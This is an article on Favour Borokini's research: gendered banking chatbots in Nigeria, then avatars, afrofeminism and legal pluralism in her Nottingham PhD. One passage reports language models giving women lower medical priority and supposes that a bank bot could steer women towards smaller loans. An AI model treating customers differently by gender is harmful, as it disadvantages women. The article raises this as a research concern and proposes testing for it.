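Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye first question whether banks need chatbots at all. Unemployment in Nigeria had reached 33.3% at the end of 2020, employment in banks had fallen from 103,610 to 95,026 in a year, and about 42% of bank staff were on contract. They suggest spending the money on hiring and training people instead. CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre, argues in *Why Are a Majority of Chatbots Female* that women will be among the first to lose work because they hold so many customer service jobs. Neither publication offers evidence that chatbots caused the fall in employment, which coincided with the pandemic.

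A bot can also reach people whom a branch does not. Abdulquadri and colleagues cite figures showing that some 60% of Nigerian adults had no account with a bank or mobile money provider, and several of the bots could help a customer open one. But none of them used a Nigerian language, although two offered foreign languages such as French. For a woman who speaks only Hausa, this is probably a greater obstacle than Temi's hairstyle. Shehu answered questions in Hausa and Kanuri as well as English, so the obstacle could be overcome.

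If a bank does want a chatbot, the authors ask its designers to consider whether it needs a gender, and they call for guidelines on gender-equal design. They also suggest using bots to subvert stereotypes by giving female characters roles that few women hold. A female investment adviser would be one example. Their own example is Leo, a male bot that does well in a field dominated by women, although they have already warned that Leo's success could make men look more capable. The same design can apparently break one stereotype and support another, so whoever writes the guidelines would have to decide which effect matters more.

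They ask government and the banks for more women across bank departments, policies that include women, and a renewed commitment to the central bank's Sustainable Banking Principles of 2012. These requests are broad, and a regulator could not work out from them what to do about Temi. CIPIT's *The Default Gender in AI Assistant Technologies* proposes more specifically that companies examine a female default as part of a data protection impact assessment. But such assessments deal with the handling of personal data, and a bank can give its bot a woman's face without collecting any.

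### From scripts to language models

In 2020 most of the bots offered a menu. A customer typed a number or letter and received a prewritten answer. When the researchers asked Temi where to find a cash machine, it could not answer. If the bank disliked what Temi's lines implied about women, an employee could rewrite them in an afternoon.

A language model generates each reply from patterns learned from text, so there is no complete script to correct. Nigerian banks have so far used these models mostly for internal work. TechCabal reported that by July 2025, staff were using ChatGPT and similar tools to draft emails and interpret legal documents, and UBA was developing small language models for compliance and fraud detection. If banks use language models to run Temi or Leo, the chapter's method of looking at names and pictures will miss much of what customers experience.

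Removing the name and picture would not necessarily make the assistant neutral either. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people typically thought of ChatGPT as male, but thought of it as female when the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a problem with offering customers a choice. If two agents have the same personality and differ only in voice, users can choose only by gender. But if the designers distinguish the female agent by making it warmer and more deferential, they reintroduce the stereotype.

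Customers disagree about how much this matters. Fitranisa and Ramadhiansyah (2026), in *Gendered Meanings in AI-Mediated Customer Communication*, interviewed four users of female chatbots at Indonesian banks and telephone companies. One man found the chatbots friendlier and more patient, one woman cared only whether the bot solved her problem, and another woman thought they reflected the association of service work with women. Four people cannot represent customers in Indonesia or Nigeria, but similar interviews would begin to supply the evidence from customers that the Nigerian argument lacks.

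A chatbot built on a language model might also treat female customers worse, a problem the chapter had little reason to address. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites medical cases in which models gave lower priority to heart and emergency examinations for women. A bank's model could similarly steer a woman towards a smaller loan or a more cautious investment, whatever persona the bank had given it. This would be easier to test than an effect on society's view of women, because the bank could submit identical enquiries under men's and women's names and compare the answers.

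## Doctoral research at Nottingham on the ethics of avatars

In her PhD, Borokini studies avatars, the images that people choose for themselves online, and the mostly unwritten rules about which ones they may choose. She began in 2022 at Nottingham's Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training, whose students work on digital identity, personal data and the creative use of data. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, funds the centre together with the university and more than 40 industry partners.

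Borokini's primary supervisor is Oliver Butler, a legal scholar. Her other two supervisors are Alan Chamberlain, who works in computer science, and Lydia Farina, a philosopher.

### From virtual reality to avatars

Horizon students normally spend three months on placement with an outside organisation. Before she arrived, Borokini thought, perhaps mistakenly, that her admission depended on finding one. In *Delay is not Delilah*, she recalled sending unsolicited emails to a long list of organisations, most of which never replied. One email went to Digital Catapult, a British agency that helps companies develop and adopt new digital technology. While working in Nigeria, she had looked into a job in responsible AI there, but visa restrictions made her ineligible. A member of the agency's AI ethics team passed her email to Aki Järvinen, a technologist involved with its immersive technology lab,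 who became her main contact.

Borokini originally planned to develop an ethics framework for harms in virtual reality (VR), in which a headset places the user inside a computer-generated space, but as the research progressed she realised that avatars interested her more. She doesn't explain further, but the change came early. In the summer of 2023 she attended the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute, a three-week school at the University of St Andrews on intelligence in humans, other animals and machines. In her *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute 2023 Reflective Report*, she wrote that her research no longer centred on AI and now dealt with the opportunities and difficulties avatars presented for African women. AI was still part of the research because people increasingly used it to make digital images.

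Her placement at Digital Catapult, which began in April 2023, gave her another reason to look beyond harm. She met people there who wanted to make immersive technology enjoyable, and she came to think that technology policy neglected pleasure and escapism in favour of justice and equity. Studying avatars, rather than developing a framework for VR harms, let her also ask why people like appearing as someone or something else.

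### What counts as an avatar

Borokini first defined avatars as 3D visual representations of users in digital spaces. By 2026 she used the word for any digital image that represents a person, including a selfie. The wider definition includes people who have never worn a headset, but it groups selfies, which start from the person's own body even if edited afterwards, with VR avatars, which can give users a body of another race, sex or species. Some of the ethical questions in the thesis, such as whether a white person may use a black avatar, hardly arise with an ordinary selfie.

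She set herself three research questions:

1. How do African women perceive avatars and their affordances, meaning the things that avatars let people do?
2. How do designers' values become part of the design and use of avatars?
3. What would a legal and ethical framework informed by afrofeminism look like?

The question about designers rests on the assumption that an avatar is never neutral. If an avatar editor offers thirty straight hairstyles and two braided ones, its designers have made some users easier to represent than others, perhaps without noticing. Users then add their own values when they choose a body and decide how to behave in it. At St Andrews, Borokini had objected to the idea that good technology should be invisible. She thought invisibility showed that a technology was efficient, not that it was good, and gave surveillance as an example. Similarly, users who find hairstyles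 that suit them can most easily overlook how limited the selection is.

The framework is probably the hardest part to produce. In her report on the summer school, Borokini wrote that ethics is always subjective and that people's social contexts influence what they consider ethical. If so, a designer who starts from other values has no obvious reason to accept an afrofeminist framework, unless a legislator or a platform adopts it. It could still be useful for making designers state whose needs they had in mind.

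In February 2024 she spoke about avatars at Birkbeck, University of London, at a workshop on social systems theory, which treats society as made up of communications and law as one system among several. According to Horizon CDT's *Favour Borokini invited to speak at Systems Theory, Law and Digital Media* (2024), her talk offered an afrofeminist view of "profilic communication" through images. The term "profilic" comes from the philosophers Hans-Georg Moeller and Paul D'Ambrosio, who argue that people increasingly build their identities by curating profiles for a general audience. On that view, it makes little sense to judge an avatar only by how closely it resembles its user, who may have made it to show other people what she likes, which group she belongs to or how she wants them to treat her.

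### The workshops

Borokini held three workshops in London and Bristol between December 2023 and June 2024, with over 20 participants in all. Digital Catapult helped her reach people in the industry. The university's ethics approval took longer than she had hoped, and she was surprised at how many projects the agency's lab started and finished in the meantime.

The Bristol workshop took place on 24 June 2024 at Watershed, an arts centre, and lasted two and a half hours. Anyone could apply, but Borokini particularly invited African women living in Britain and people involved in design, including artists, animators, gamers, developers and lawmakers. After introductions, the participants spent 20 to 25 minutes discussing what an avatar was and how they used avatars in their work and private lives. They then had up to half an hour to make their own avatars on laptops that Borokini provided. After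 a break, they discussed what they had made, what an ideal avatar would be, and what problems and opportunities they saw.

Making an avatar halfway through the session has an advantage over an ordinary interview. Someone who says appearance does not matter to her may discover that it does after spending ten minutes searching a menu for hair like her own. The exercise also brings designers and users together, so users can tell designers directly what is missing.

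However, an African woman might speak less freely about race in a group that includes white professionals, and the programme allowed no time for separate discussions. Over 20 people is a reasonable number for a qualitative study, but Borokini does not report how many were African women, whose perceptions are the subject of her first research question. People who give up part of a working day to talk about avatars are also likely to have stronger feelings about them than most users.

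In a small project at the summer school, Borokini had already tried story completion, a method that might have reduced this last problem. The researcher writes the opening of a story and each participant finishes it. Because participants write about an invented person, they can address a sensitive subject without speaking for themselves. Several of her fellow students imagined St Andrews under water in 2073, which she took as a sign of how attached they had become to the town.

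### "Minor" as a word for isolation

In January 2025 Borokini presented the results of her first study at the Dutch-Flemish Law and Society Association's conference in Leiden, on a panel about digital governance and vulnerability. In *Presenting My Work in Europe*, she reported that everyone she had engaged with during the project, regardless of nationality, race or gender, identified with the word "minor" as a feeling of relentless isolation.

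"Minor" can mean a person below the age of majority, whom others may legally represent and whose consent may not count, but it can also suggest a minority or somebody of little importance. Borokini does not explain which sense her participants had in mind or who first used the word. If she introduced it, some may have agreed with a word they would not have chosen themselves. Nearly everybody has felt isolated at some time, and people who agree with a word in a group discussion may have quite different experiences in mind.

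The result is also awkward for the project's design, because Borokini started from afrofeminism, which focuses on African and Black women, but found that people of every background felt isolated. She said the research had become more "ecumenical". Isolation may be common to all users but have different causes, in which case a Nigerian student and a white British designer would need different remedies. To find out, she would have to compare what each group thought had isolated them.

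She wondered how the law should and should not respond to such a feeling. This is a typical question in socio-legal research, which examines how law and other rules work in people's lives. Borokini asked users what constrained them, then considered whether law contributed to those constraints or could help address them. A conventional legal study would instead look for the statutes and judgments that apply to avatars. She contrasted her approach with her legal training in Nigeria and wrote that the conference made her feel validated in seeking people out.

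### The unsold cakes

Borokini developed the argument about race in an essay for the blog of the Socio-Legal Studies Association, a British scholarly society. Horizon CDT posted the essay on its site in May 2026. She had already presented the central story on a poster, which won second place at the centre's 2025 start-of-year event.

Participants in one of Borokini's workshops discussed whether white people should use black avatars in VR. A white participant described a cake sale, perhaps in support of reproductive rights, that offered cakes representing vaginas, some black and some white. Nobody felt comfortable buying the black ones, so they went unsold. The participant told this story to explain why she was ethically opposed to designing black avatars. She had never experienced racial discrimination, and taking on a black body in VR seemed to her as inappropriate as eating one of the black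 cakes.

Borokini noticed a passing remark that the black cakes had gone unsold. The buyers had avoided them out of respect for black women, so only the cakes depicting white bodies sold. To Borokini, the remark suggested a faint awareness that this refusal had done harm, which she calls "juridogenic". The sociologist Carol Smart coined the word for harm caused by law itself, by analogy with "iatrogenic", which describes illness caused by medical treatment.

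The essay's second story is about Borokini herself. While planning a film about Africans in Nottingham, she approached a filmmaker whose work she admired, and they discussed logistics and rates with some excitement. Near the end of the conversation, the filmmaker, a white woman, said she was uneasy about taking the job from a black filmmaker. Borokini tried to explain why this did not matter to her. They talked about finding a black understudy, but after a few more emails the filmmaker stopped replying.

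A norm that was supposed to help black people had left Borokini, who is black, without a filmmaker. She had lived in Britain for less than four years, and many of her friends were also international students, so she had no network that could easily lead her to black-owned businesses. She also didn't think of choosing people by race, since she came from a country where almost everyone is black.

She concludes from the two stories, and others she does not describe, that an ethical value can reach the end of its usefulness. Inclusivity began as a protection for minorities, but people can apply it so rigidly that they avoid those minorities. She adds that African migrants arrive with their own histories and hopes of friendship and love, and find that in Britain these blur into "blackness", an identity with its own ethical rules. For a cautious white person, the safest way to follow those rules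 is to keep a distance. Borokini proposes no replacement and says she is unsure what should come next.

### Legal pluralism

She analyses such unwritten rules using legal pluralism, the existence of several systems of rules side by side. In Nigeria, statutes and court decisions operate alongside customary law, which varies between communities, and Islamic law, which is most important in the north. An avatar user might similarly be subject to state law, the platform's terms of service, the conditions set by the artist who made the avatar, and other users' ideas about who may wear it.

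Borokini also finds much of the scholarship on legal pluralism naive about the harm that customary systems do, and thinks it fails to reflect the work of feminist litigators who challenge those systems in African courts. In *Ukeje v Ukeje* (2014), for example, Nigeria's Supreme Court held that an Igbo custom barring daughters from inheriting their father's estate was unconstitutional. Scholars who value custom mainly as an alternative to state law may overlook women who need state courts to overrule it.

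She is equally suspicious of the norms around avatars. Once she has identified a norm as something like law, she can ask whom it harms. She compares how such norms become established to precedent, where courts follow earlier decisions. When one designer declines to make a black avatar on ethical grounds, the next has a reason to do the same, and eventually neither remembers what the rule was for.

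Scholars have long disagreed about how broadly to define "law". If it includes a shopper's unease at a cake stall, it may include every social convention, and calling something law then conveys very little. The Nigerian comparison is also limited because a daughter excluded from an inheritance can ask a court to strike down the custom. Borokini could not appeal to anybody against the filmmaker's decision, and no institution has the authority to repeal the norm behind it. People would have to persuade one another to change it, which may be why she ends the essay by inviting readers to imagine an alternative.

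### Testing the argument

The essay rests on two anecdotes, and both have other explanations. Borokini heard about the cake sale from one participant. When Borokini retold the story, some listeners said it was only chocolate cake, or that vanilla was more popular, which she disputes. Others asked who had designed the cakes and for whom. The story is better evidence of the participant's reasoning than of the shoppers' motives, because the participant told it to explain what she herself would not do.

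Borokini's friends thought that the filmmaker had not wanted to work with her and had found a polite excuse. Borokini had hardly considered this possibility, which she found much worse. If her friends were right, the norm did not cause the refusal, but it would still have made an unfriendly decision look considerate, because other people accept the norm.

Even if the filmmaker was sincere, the norm may not have failed. She wanted the work to go to a black filmmaker, who might have needed it more than Borokini needed that particular collaborator. Black British filmmakers can face discrimination whether or not a client from Nigeria thinks in terms of race. The harm to Borokini would be easier to justify if the filmmaker had recommended someone else, but in the essay she suggests nobody, and the search for a replacement fails.

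Research with Black VR users shows why people want some protective norm. For *Black immersive virtuality*, DeVeaux, Han and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 Black users of VRChat, a platform where people meet through avatars. The interviewees dealt with racial inequity and designs in which whiteness was the default. Some learned to make avatars themselves, and they had to consider how others marginalised Black bodies in VR before deciding how to appear.

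In an experiment with 41 Black users, the same researchers examined how much each person's physical features differed from their avatar's. Users whose avatars differed more from them felt less present in the virtual space. When there was no virtual mirror, they also felt less as though the avatar's body were their own. These are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that a poor selection of avatars can make the experience worse for Black users.

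This evidence partly supports both sides. The inequity is real, so Borokini cannot treat concern about race in VR as outdated. But a white designer who refuses on principle to make Black avatars does nothing to reduce the inequity and leaves more of the work to Black users. It is unknown whether such refusals contribute much to the shortage. Designers may also neglect Black avatars because they expect fewer sales or never think of them.

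Separating the design of black avatars from their use removes much of the difficulty. A white designer who adds darker skin tones and braided hair to an editor gives Black users more choice without pretending to be anyone. A white user who wears a black avatar may mislead the people she meets, or use it to mock. The workshop was discussing the use of black avatars, but the participant objected to designing them. A narrower norm could discourage impersonation and still encourage designers to serve everybody, taking advice from Black users and paying them for it. Borokini's stories are a good reason to revise the norm in this way, but they do not show that it has to be abandoned.

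### Later work and current position

Borokini returned to the subject of African women with a study of African women lawyers in Britain. She presented early findings on 13 June 2025 at a workshop on feminist jurisprudence at the University of Oxford, in a talk about African women's experiences as doctoral candidates in law. Horizon CDT reported that she described complex and often overlooked realities in academic and legal settings, but it gave no details and did not say whether the study is part of her thesis.

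From 2023 to 2025, she was also a Fellow of Cumberland Lodge, a charity in Windsor Great Park that works on the causes and effects of social division. She was one of ten doctoral students in her cohort, whose research ranged from human rights in Myanmar to gravitational wave astronomy. Fellows contribute to the charity's conferences, podcasts, webinars and publications.

Her last confirmed position, in May 2026, was PhD researcher at Nottingham. Horizon CDT's *Celebrating Our Summer 2026 PhD Graduates* (2026), published that August, lists nine people and does not include her. There appears to be no public announcement that she has submitted her thesis or received the degree.

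The project she had wanted the filmmaker for did receive funding. She first presented it in a five-minute pitch in May 2025. Horizon CDT's *Year 3 CDT Students Pitch Impact Plans* (2025) describes it as an immersive exhibition about identity, avatars and technology across global cultures. A year later she had narrowed it to Africans in Nottingham. Participants would visit museums and libraries, design 3D avatars, and compare their own photographs with the way these institutions represented people. Borokini hoped this would help them decide how to tell their migration stories. She planned to film the process and show the film alongside an exhibition.

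Horizon CDT's *Impact Grants* lists an £11,000 award to Borokini for "African Nottingham", a series of workshops and an exhibition on African diasporic ethics for technologies that create images. The centre listed the project as ongoing in November 2026. Students can hold these grants in the final year of a PhD or immediately after submitting, so it is unclear from the award whether she has submitted her thesis.
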